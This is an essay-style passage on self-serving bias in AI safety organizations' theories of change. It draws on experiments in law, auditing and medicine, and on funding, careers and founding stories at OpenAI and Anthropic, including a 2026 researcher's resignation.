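# Self-serving bias in organizations' theories of change for AI safety

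## Theories of change, and what makes one self-serving

A theory of change is an organization's account of how its work leads, step by step, to the result it wants, compared with what would happen without that work. Every organization that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence has one, written down or not. A company may believe it makes AI safer by building it carefully, a charity by training researchers, and a campaign group by pressing governments to halt AI development. If outsiders accept the account, the organization gains: donors give, and good people apply for jobs. Critics therefore ask whether people in these organizations believe their accounts because the evidence favors them or because the belief benefits them. Companies that warn about AI while building it face this question most often, but it applies equally to charities, funders and the critics themselves.

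### The risk and the organizations

Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or another loss from which humanity could never recover, such as permanently losing control of its future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns that people may misuse a model, for example to build a biological weapon, and that developers may lose control of one.

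These worries are mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build them. Anthropic is the usual example of a safety-focused lab, a company that builds frontier models and gives reducing AI risk as a main reason for existing. Other organizations in the field don't build frontier models. METR, a nonprofit, tests what these models can do and how dangerous that makes them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI. Much of the nonprofit work depends on a few large philanthropic funders, above all Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025.

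### A theory of change, written out

The term "theory of change" comes from people who plan and evaluate social programs. The Center for Human Environments' *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (2003) describe working backward from a long-term goal, asking what would have to change first, and what before that, until the chain reaches something the organization can do. *Theory of Change*, a guide from Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that evaluates anti-poverty programs, gives a simple example: training leads to knowledge, people apply the knowledge as skills, and the skills raise their income. Each link in such a chain is an assumption, and shortening this one to "training leads to higher income" would leave out the steps where things go wrong.

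Here is an invented chain for an AI organization:

1. A small nonprofit tests new frontier models, before release, for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. The tests turn up a dangerous ability that the company's own staff missed.
3. The company adds safeguards or delays the release.
4. Fewer people get usable help with weapons, and the risk of a catastrophe falls.
5. Without the nonprofit, nobody else would have caught the problem in time.

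The last line is the comparison, and the whole argument depends on it. If a government institute would have run the same tests a week later, the nonprofit has achieved very little, however good its work. Let R₁ be the risk if the organization acts and R₀ the risk if it does nothing. The claim is that R₁ is smaller than R₀. Doing something useful along the way doesn't guarantee this. R₁ could even be larger, for example if the tests give a company false confidence and it releases a model that it would otherwise have held back.

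If someone gives each of lines 2 to 5 in such a chain a probability of 0.8, assuming the lines before it hold, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. Someone who gives each line 0.6 gets about 0.13. People could reasonably differ by that much about a single line on a question this uncertain. But four such differences in the same direction triple the answer, and none of them need look like bias on its own.

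Nobody will ever observe R₀, because there is only one world in which to develop advanced AI. An evaluator of job training, by contrast, can compare trainees with similar people who had no training. The people who estimate R₀ are also very often the people whose salaries depend on its being high. The best-known case is the frontier argument, which holds that a safety-focused lab reduces risk by building frontier models itself. Amodei's version ends by comparing the risk with Anthropic to the risk if it did not exist.

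Organizations can partly counter this bias by saying in advance what would show their theory of change to be wrong. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 forum post, called on labs building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) to state publicly that their work could cause extinction, why they think it lowers the risk all the same, and which verifiable observations would make them consider stopping.

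### What self-serving bias is

In the context of theories of change, self-serving bias is the tendency to favor conclusions that benefit oneself, usually without noticing. A person or organization has a stake in a conclusion if they gain something when others accept it, such as money, a job, status, or a good opinion of themselves. The bias typically works through motivated reasoning, which means gathering and weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants to reach. A manager who searches a critical report for errors but skims a favorable one is reasoning this way, and may still feel thorough.

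*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) uses the term in roughly this sense for lawsuits. It defines a bias as a systematic departure from some rule of good judgment. Self-serving bias appears in lawsuits when plaintiffs, as a group, expect systematically more from a trial than defendants do.

Psychologists often use the term more narrowly, for the tendency to take credit for good outcomes and blame circumstances for bad ones (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008, *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*). Drivers, for example, blame the weather for an accident and credit their own alertness for a near miss. Groups and companies do the same. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, found the pattern in letters to shareholders from 208 annual reports in Singapore, replicating the result of a 1983 study. The narrow sense covers only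 explanations of past events, while the broad sense also covers forecasts, such as whether a rival would slow down if one's own company did. The narrow sense still matters for a theory of change, because an AI company that credits its culture for every careful launch and blames its rivals for every rushed one will learn the wrong lesson about whether its strategy works.

### What it is not

Self-serving bias is different from lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. People influenced by self-serving bias believe what they say, so they are not lying even if they are badly wrong.

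Self-serving bias also differs from marketing, although critics often allege both. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that he was scaring people into rules that would favor the company. The technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That reply is relevant to Sacks's accusation, because marketing means choosing a message for its effect on an audience, but it doesn't address bias, which concerns what people think in private. Flattering beliefs can even be stronger in private. Shepperd and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants claimed more credit for their group's success when they expected the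 claim to stay private than when they expected the group to see it.

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a stake could sway a judgment, whether or not it does. Most of the careful thinking about these conflicts comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors who assess their drugs. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* says that finding a conflict of interest is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it. Doctors commonly protest that they would never let money influence them. The National Academies reply that outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and that money may influence a doctor unconsciously. The chapter also argues against judging doctors by their decisions instead, because most of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and those who can may only manage to after the damage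 has occurred. Conflict-of-interest rules focus mostly on money because it is easy to count. The National Academies do not think it necessarily corrupts more than ambition or the wish for recognition.

A selection effect is a pattern of belief produced by who joins, stays or gets funding, without anyone changing their mind. If only people who already think frontier development is wise apply to a frontier lab, nearly all its employees will hold that view, even though no employee has distorted the evidence. Their agreement is weak evidence that the view is right, but it would be wrong to accuse them of talking themselves into it.

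Honest mistakes are the hardest thing to distinguish from bias. *Bias*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2022 book by the philosopher Thomas Kelly, describes Kelly's view that bias is a systematic departure from a norm. A referee is biased if his bad calls favor one team, but merely incompetent if they fall at random. The reviewer objects that a referee who misreads the same rule in the same way every time, against both teams equally, is making a systematic error, yet it seems odd to call him biased. The objection looks right, at least for self-serving bias, where the errors have to favor the judge's own side. So a single error isn't enough to show bias. A lab that underestimates how fast its rivals will move may just be bad at forecasting, but if its forecasts go wrong mainly where accurate ones would have gone against its interests, bias becomes the better explanation.

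### Four invented cases

Imagine a lab whose founders sincerely believe that some safety techniques can only be found by working on frontier models. They build the models, find the techniques and publish them, and existential risk falls. The founders were right, but they may still have been biased, depending on how they arrived at their belief. They may have paid hostile experts to attack the plan and changed it twice, or they may have stopped asking questions once they reached the answer that let them raise money, and got lucky. Kelly has a similar example, retold in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in which someone believes on no evidence that pit bulls are dangerous. In the example they are dangerous, so the belief is true, but it is still biased.

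Now suppose the same founders are wrong, and their models increase risk by spurring rivals to move faster. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a similar case. A shipowner has doubts about his aging emigrant ship, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has weathered many storms, decides to trust in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks with everyone aboard, and he collects the insurance. Clifford argues that the owner's sincerity is no defense, because he got his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. The owner would be just as guilty, Clifford says, if the ship had been sound and made many more voyages, since his guilt depends on how he came by his belief.

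Clifford blames his shipowner for having "knowingly and willingly" worked himself into his conviction. That blame may not apply to a lab, since self-serving bias mostly works unnoticed. But Clifford's logical point doesn't depend on blame. Whether a ship arrives or sinks does not show whether her owner inspected her, and the mistaken founders may have read misleading evidence fairly.

The third lab is run by a cynic who privately thinks existential risk is nonsense and talks about it only to attract recruits and government contracts. To keep up the act, the lab publishes good safety research, rivals adopt it, and the risk, which was real, goes down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". A prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false. The comrade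 happens to be there, and the captors arrest him. Like the cynic, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. Exposing the cynic would prove dishonesty but would not reveal a flaw in the plan. It would not prove self-serving bias about existential risk either, because the cynic never believed in it.

The last case is a charity, which has no shareholders. It runs a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, compares it with the other things it could do, and sincerely concludes that the fellowship is the best use of its money. This is a suspicious convergence, because the option the charity judges best for the world is the one it already runs. A different conclusion would threaten the staff's jobs and their belief that their last five years were well spent. How suspicious to be depends a good deal on the order of events. The agreement is expected if the founders surveyed twenty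 options and then picked the fellowship, but more surprising if the fellowship came before the survey. The strength of the claim matters too, since far more programs are good than are the best of twenty.

Suppose twenty charities with the same aim each conclude that their own program is the best use of the next donation. Barring ties, at least nineteen of them are wrong. That would be strong evidence that something other than the merits is shaping their conclusions, but it would not show which charity, if any, is right. It also would not establish bias, because people may have joined the charity they already thought best.

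A defender who says that a lab's leaders "really believe it" has answered an accusation of lying, and perhaps one of marketing, but not one of self-serving bias, since Clifford's shipowner was sincere too. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, consistently grants that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned about the problem while still attacking the company. A critic who says "they profit from it" has established a conflict of interest. That is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't show that the theory is self-serving, because the founders who paid hostile experts to attack their plan had the same conflict. Asking the leaders whether they have guarded against bias will not settle much either. When Babcock and colleagues told participants in a mock legal dispute about self-serving bias, the participants expected to see it in their opponents and seemed to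 think that they were immune.

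## What experiments show about interest and judgment

If people can't find their own bias by looking for it, the evidence has to come from comparing them with others. An experimenter can give two groups the same facts but different stakes, then check whether their judgments differ. If the stakes are assigned at random, a difference between the groups can't be a selection effect. Nobody can run this experiment on whole AI companies, but psychologists and economists have run it on students, auditors and competitive debaters. Their results give a fair idea of when a stake changes what people believe, and by how much.

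### Why wanting is not enough

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews psychological research on how people's motives affect their reasoning. Kunda distinguishes wanting an accurate answer from wanting a particular one. People who want a particular answer come to believe it only if they can build a case that they think would persuade a neutral observer. Bias enters when they search their memory for facts that support the answer they want, without realizing that a different wish would have turned up different facts. A student who hopes to do well may recall her past successes more readily than her failures, and may devise a theory about why people with her personality succeed.

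People believe what they want to believe, in Kunda's words, "only to the extent that reason permits". In one experiment in Kunda's review, researchers led some students to think that introversion helps people succeed academically, and others to think that extraversion does. The first group then described themselves as more introverted than the second group did. But most of the first group had been extraverts to begin with, and they shaded what they remembered about themselves only enough to describe themselves as milder extraverts.

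Self-serving bias needs room for interpretation, and some links in a theory of change leave much more room than others. A company that wants to believe its model can't help anyone build a weapon will struggle to keep believing it after testers have used the model to plan one. It can much more easily keep believing that a rival would have released the same model six months later, because no test can contradict that. Nearly all estimates of R₀, the risk if the organization did nothing, are similarly untestable. If self-serving bias shapes a theory of change, it should therefore appear mostly in the comparison with what would have happened if the organization had done nothing, and much less in claims that outsiders can check.

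In the 1970s, critics pointed out that researchers could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without assuming that people's wishes affected their judgment. For example, someone who usually succeeds expects to succeed, so when she fails she reasonably suspects bad luck. Kunda calls this the most damaging criticism of the early work. Some later experiments avoid this problem. In one that she describes, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while among men consumption made no difference. Heavy consumers may well know different things about caffeine than light consumers do, but that should have affected the men too.

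Kunda also found good evidence that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to others. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, though, this helped only when people knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments. Telling them after they had read it, but before they answered, had no effect, so much of the distortion seems to happen while people are taking in the evidence.

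### One lawsuit, two sides

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) describes a well-known experiment that supports the same conclusion. Pairs of students played a motorcyclist and the car driver he was suing for $100,000 after an accident. Both students got the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas case, and both knew this. A Texas judge had read the same material and set an award of $30,560, which the students did not know. Each student guessed the award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and named a settlement that would be fair from a neutral point of view. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Delay cost both of them legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied.

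Half the pairs learned who was the plaintiff before they read the case. In those pairs, the plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $18,500 more than the defendants expected, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs read the case and guessed the award before learning their roles, just before negotiating. Their guesses differed by about $7,000, which can only be chance, since nobody had a side yet. Only 6 percent of these pairs failed to settle.

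Earlier studies had found that pairs with more lopsided expectations settled less often, but this could have been because stubborn people both guess high and bargain hard. The experimenters ruled this out by changing only when people learned their roles. After the negotiation, the students also rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, reports that the ratings favored the students' own sides more when they had known their roles while reading. The experimenters had expected something like this because they hypothesized, as Autor (2006) summarizes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

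When Babcock and colleagues used the same lawsuit with 98 MBA students, plaintiffs who received no special instructions predicted an award almost $22,000 higher than defendants did, a large gap relative to the award itself. Across all pairs, including those asked to list the weaknesses of their own case, the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $41,800 in pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 in pairs that settled.

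*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019), the main published replication, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading. But the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis, which measures how far new data should shift belief between rival hypotheses, moved most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication successful, which seems generous. Their results support the proposed mechanism more than the size of the effect, since the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the original finding but not the size of the gap between 28 and 6 percent.

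In both experiments, people who had read the same pages disagreed about which parts were important. This was enough to bias their judgments, even though no one hid a document or invented a fact. Two people who read the same evidence about whether other AI companies would slow down if one dropped out could easily disagree in the same way.

### Arguing for a side and believing it

Lawyers argue for clients they privately think will lose, and perhaps the head of an AI company can likewise make a confident public case while keeping a sober private estimate. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can keep what they argue separate from what they privately believe.

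In one experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent advising each. They all read the same information about a company that was for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They were instructed to be as impartial as they could, and they earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The panel valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

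Some of these agents earned a fixed fee and gained nothing by favoring their clients. Others earned more if the price suited the client, or hoped that the client would reward them with future business. These differences in incentives made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates. The experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it is weak evidence that money doesn't bias people, but it is much better evidence that people can become biased without a financial incentive.

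The agents knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a second experiment with the same basic design, 57 percent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent were. So when an organization's leaders say they have allowed for their own bias, they may be sincere but may have allowed for only part of it.

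Moore and colleagues also tested professionals, giving 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Auditors who imagined that the company being audited had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference was small, and one this size would occur by chance about one time in 27 if the imagined client had no effect. It appeared even though the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". When the auditors worked out their own valuations, the two groups did not differ significantly. The study did not ask the auditors for their private opinions, so the evidence about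 private belief comes from the volunteers.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied debaters at international competitions, where they are randomly assigned a side. Although debaters practice arguing for positions they didn't choose, their beliefs about relevant facts shifted toward their assigned side, and they became more confident in that side's position. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and even when the payment for accurate answers was ten times larger.

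Self-serving bias may not be the right name for this. The debaters had no reason to want their side to be true until they drew it, and Moore and colleagues say it is hard to call their fixed-fee agents self-serving. Part of the effect may come from memory, because people most easily recall the arguments they have just made. Someone judging a theory of change doesn't need to settle this, since the belief is less reliable either way. A policy director who has spent three years explaining why her company must build frontier models has rehearsed one side of the question hundreds of times. Her honest opinion would probably lean that way even if she owned no shares. A campaigner who has spent three years demanding a halt has the same problem in the other direction.

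### Putting more into one's own choice

The stake can also be a person's own record. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play a company executive deciding which of two divisions should get extra research money. Some then read that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and others that it had done badly, regardless of which division they had picked. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the divisions. A comparison group skipped the first decision and read that a predecessor had made it.

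Students who had chosen a division themselves and watched it fail gave it the most money, about $13 million on average. The other three groups each averaged less than $10 million. Giving more to a struggling division can be reasonable, since it may need the money more, but students who had inherited the failing choice saw the same results and gave less. Those who had made the choice themselves seem to have given extra because they wanted their first decision to have been right.

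If this carries over to AI organizations, their founders are the least well placed to judge whether the founding strategy has failed, and disappointing results may make them more committed to it. A board member who joined later has less to defend. A company could test this by asking recent arrivals, before they have argued for the strategy in public, whether they would adopt it if the company were starting today. Because recent arrivals chose to join, their approval would be weaker evidence than their doubts.

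### When organizations pay for the answer

The experiments described so far tested individuals making a few judgments in a single afternoon. The best evidence on organizations comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the studies of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who funded them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers had too little data to say whether sponsorship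 affected findings on harmful side effects.

Poor trial quality does not seem to explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the standard quality checks, and somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But a sponsor can get a better result at almost every other point without reporting a false number. It can compare its drug with a weak competitor or with too low a dose of a strong one, or measure the outcome on which the drug does best. It can publish successes promptly and leave failures unpublished. It can also word its conclusions generously, and the review found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others.

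Some of the difference may not be bias. Companies mostly fund large trials of products that did well in earlier research, so more of those trials should succeed. Because sponsors weren't assigned to studies at random, the review can't show how much of the gap comes from how companies choose which products to test.

An AI company makes many of the same choices when it studies its own effect on the world. It decides which dangers to test for, which competitor to compare itself with, and which findings to publish. A research charity makes a similar choice when it reports on the careers of the people it trained but not those of the applicants it turned away.

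The choice of comparison has also caused trouble in labor negotiations. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own, since salaries there would guide what counted as fair pay. Each side's answers were biased in its own favor. Autor notes that negotiators may have named convenient districts on purpose, and that the study wasn't an experiment. Still, naming a comparable district is much like estimating R₀. A lab that asks what would happen without it can picture its most reckless rival taking its place, while its critics can picture a calmer industry, and neither is absurd.

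Interest can also affect how people judge rules. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which physicians showed motivated bias in judging conflict-of-interest rules for their own profession. Financial planners showed a similar and stronger pattern. The economist George Loewenstein, one of the researchers, got the idea when he heard objections to a hospital's new policy and wondered whether they would sound as ridiculous if they seemed to be about another field. AI companies have detailed opinions about AI regulation and often know more about the technology than the people writing the rules, just as the physicians knew more about medicine than most people who might regulate it.

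### From the laboratory to an AI company

There seems to be no published experiment on whether having a stake changes what AI researchers or executives believe about strategy. The closest recent work is a literature review in which Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) ask how biases that psychologists have found elsewhere might affect AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They suggest, for example, that people judging an AI project's chances may neglect how often similar projects have succeeded. They chose the biases partly for their apparent relevance to AI, and they propose experiments to test their predictions. Their review offers plausible hypotheses but no evidence that people at AI companies are biased.

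The argument therefore relies on evidence from other fields, which differ greatly from AI safety, most obviously in the size of the stakes. In the lawsuit experiment, $10,000 in damages was worth $1 to the students. Larger stakes don't necessarily make people think more clearly, because they raise the reward for a comfortable answer as well as the harm from a wrong one. At an AI company, the belief that it should build frontier models brings in salaries and investment this year. If the belief is wrong, the harm may come much later, and it falls on everyone.

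People who fear that AI could kill everyone have a motive to be accurate that no student had, because they would die too. This is a good reason to expect less bias from them, but it is hard to say how much less. As Kunda explicitly notes, most of the evidence that wanting accuracy helps comes from people who had no preferred answer. The agents and debaters wanted both to be accurate and to reach a particular answer, and paying them for accuracy did not remove the bias, although a few dollars is a much weaker incentive than survival. Kunda also notes that trying harder helps only when people have a better method of reasoning and recognize that it is better, and this condition may matter more. Nobody has a proven method for forecasting how rival AI companies will respond to one another over the next ten years.

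The students eventually learned what the judge had awarded, but no AI company will ever learn its R₀, which makes the bias harder to correct. Even good feedback might not help much. Babcock and colleagues argue that litigants would need to lose at trial repeatedly before they noticed a pattern, and might then conclude that the judges were unfair. They cite research suggesting that experienced trial lawyers and negotiators also have the bias.

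The experiments were also short. A bias that appears within an hour might fade as people calm down and talk to others, or it might harden as they hire colleagues, raise money and make promises. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) lean toward the view that it hardens. Their theory of "moral seduction" is meant to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. But the theory is about accountants and the scandals of the early 2000s, and no one has followed the beliefs of AI company staff over several years to see whether bias fades or hardens.

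Organizations can catch errors that individuals miss, at least if someone inside is free to object, but the medical evidence is discouraging. Drug trials have written protocols, trained statisticians and regulators who read the results, yet sponsored trials still come out more favorable than unsponsored ones. An AI company's reasoning about whether it should exist faces no checks as demanding. However, the medical figures describe published studies rather than beliefs, and some of the people involved may have biased the results knowingly.

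None of the measured effects is enormous. The auditors' judgments shifted by eight percentage points, the debaters' by less than those of laboratory participants, and the drug studies' results by about a quarter to a third. An effect of that size can decide a close question, but it won't persuade a well-informed staff of something plainly silly. Critics who explain a company's entire strategy by its interests are assuming a much larger effect than these studies found. They could reply that the frontier argument leaves more room for interpretation than an accounting problem does, and that small errors at each step of an argument compound. Both replies are fair, but they are guesses, because nobody has measured the size of the effect in this setting.

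Researchers could measure this bias fairly cheaply. They could show staff at several AI companies the same safety policy, tell half that it came from their own employer and half that it came from a rival, and ask how much it would reduce the risk. They could do the same with grant proposals at a funder, or with a campaign plan at an organization that wants to halt AI development. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how far people's judgment of a plan depends on whose it is.

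## How funding, careers, founding stories and revenue shape a strategy

Experimenters assign the stakes in laboratory studies, but in AI organizations they come mainly from investors, people's careers, the story of why the organization exists, and paying customers. Any of these can bias a person's judgment, as taking a side in the lawsuit biased the students. They can also determine which plans grow and which people stay, which can shift an organization's strategy toward its interests even if everyone in it reasons well.

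### Funding

Two hypothetical small groups have equally good plans for reducing the risk from AI. One wants to build frontier models, which takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power but produces something to sell. The other wants to persuade existing companies to slow down, which takes a dozen people and an office. Investors who want a return can only fund the first. Five years later, the first group has thousands of employees and regular meetings with governments, while the second still has a dozen people. No investor compared the two plans for safety. But a newcomer would see that most experienced people in the field build frontier models, and might conclude that experts had weighed both plans and preferred that one.

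The money also makes the plan hard to change. The first group will need to raise more next year, and it can do so only by continuing the work investors want to fund. If its leaders came to suspect that the second group was right, they might have to close the company to act on that suspicion.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, including $38 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders. By 2017 its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars a year, which OpenAI describes as far more than any of them expected to raise as a nonprofit. That November, Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president, wrote in his notes that Musk had told him donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the figure of $10 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers would not donate on that scale either, but would invest in return for a share of future profits.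 So OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which is the part that grew. Investors in two later rounds reportedly got the right to take back tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

The main reason to doubt that funding shaped OpenAI's strategy is that its leaders seem to have decided they needed enormous computers before they had investors to please. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, wrote to Musk that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster of computers had recently become 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI (2024) published the email along with one from July, in which Sutskever also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. That prediction was wrong, but he was largely right about computing power.

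That supports the founders' judgment about how to build AGI, but Sutskever's figures don't show that OpenAI would make the world safer by building it. The argument also doesn't help the imaginary group with a dozen people and an office. Philanthropists fund some groups like that, but on a far smaller scale.

### Careers

An AI researcher who joins a frontier lab gets a salary and shares in the company. The shares usually vest over time, so she has to stay to receive them all. After two years most of her friends may be colleagues, and she has explained to her parents why the work is important. Then she reads a good argument that her employer is making the world more dangerous. If she accepts it, she may lose her income, her unvested shares, her friends and her idea of herself as one of the careful people within a few weeks, whereas she keeps them all if she finds a flaw in it. Kunda found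 that people need a plausible reason to believe what they want to believe, so she will need one to dismiss the argument.

People at frontier labs can usually find a justification for their work. In a comment on the forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee wrote that colleagues absolutely do justify their work by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't. They may be right that somebody else would. But people in very different jobs at very different companies can say the same thing, so it is weak evidence that their own work does any good.

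The best-known case of someone walking away is that of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and it would be self-improving if it could build its own successors. He also wrote that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

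Coxon's complaint was narrower than most of the coverage. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making this decision alone and called for more coordination between them. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he also suggested that even a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary.

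Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This may be his most useful observation about self-serving bias, because R₀ looks higher when rivals seem reckless. However, it is thin evidence, since it is one person's impression after four months.

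Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest. Coxon left two months short of that and got none. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, and his host at a Stanford University conversation on November 9, a political scientist, asked why he had not given them up. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. People ridiculed him online, and within days he reversed himself and promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organizations, without naming any, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He had also admitted at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to resign. He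 said he might have done more good by staying to work on safety, and might even go back.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and that people at the company did believe AI could kill all humans. His own estimate of the chance was more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

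Coxon's resignation alone can't show whether shares buy loyalty, since he left before he had any but also gave them up by leaving. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and presumably left with vested shares. If unvested shares keep people from leaving, resignations should cluster before people have much to lose and soon after a large block vests. A company could check this in its own records. Coxon's remaining stake gave him a reason to go easy on OpenAI, and he didn't. His criticism of Anthropic is harder to weigh because it could help OpenAI by hurting its chief rival, though it would be a stretch to suppose that this was his motive.

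Hubinger, who has a senior job at Anthropic, said publicly in his reply that the company has no plan for the central problem it was founded to work on. This is a good reason to doubt that careers have much influence on what people at Anthropic believe, because someone whose salary controlled his beliefs would hardly have written it. But the reply doesn't test the belief in which Hubinger has the largest stake, that he should keep working at Anthropic. Deciding that he should stop would end his career there, while he can think the danger is enormous and still keep his job. The danger even makes the job seem more important. Nothing in his reply suggests that he reached his view of Anthropic unfairly.

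The OpenAI employee who commented on the forum post guesses that quite a few people there, especially senior ones, are no longer driven by money, because anyone very good who mainly wants money leaves after a few years. Those who stay may want to accomplish something great or help shape the future, or they may just like writing code. If he is right, salaries and shares matter less than outsiders think. But people who want to help shape the future still have a stake in the company, because that is harder to do after leaving.

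### Founding stories

People who start an organization have to explain why the world needs it. The explanation attracts the first recruits and donors, who repeat it to the next ones. It usually includes a goal, such as making AI go well, and a means, such as doing research as a nonprofit. If the means becomes a burden years later, the staff ask whether a different one would serve the goal better. They are much less likely to ask whether the goal still requires their organization, because they joined on the assumption that it did. If they never question that assumption, almost any change that keeps the organization running and competitive will seem to serve the goal.

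OpenAI's history shows this possibility unusually well, because its leaders gave a reason for each change and a lawsuit later exposed some of their private notes. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and therefore better able to focus on a positive human impact. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, said more bluntly in 2017, "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes this remark. It also quotes Brockman as saying that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, not for OpenAI to build it.

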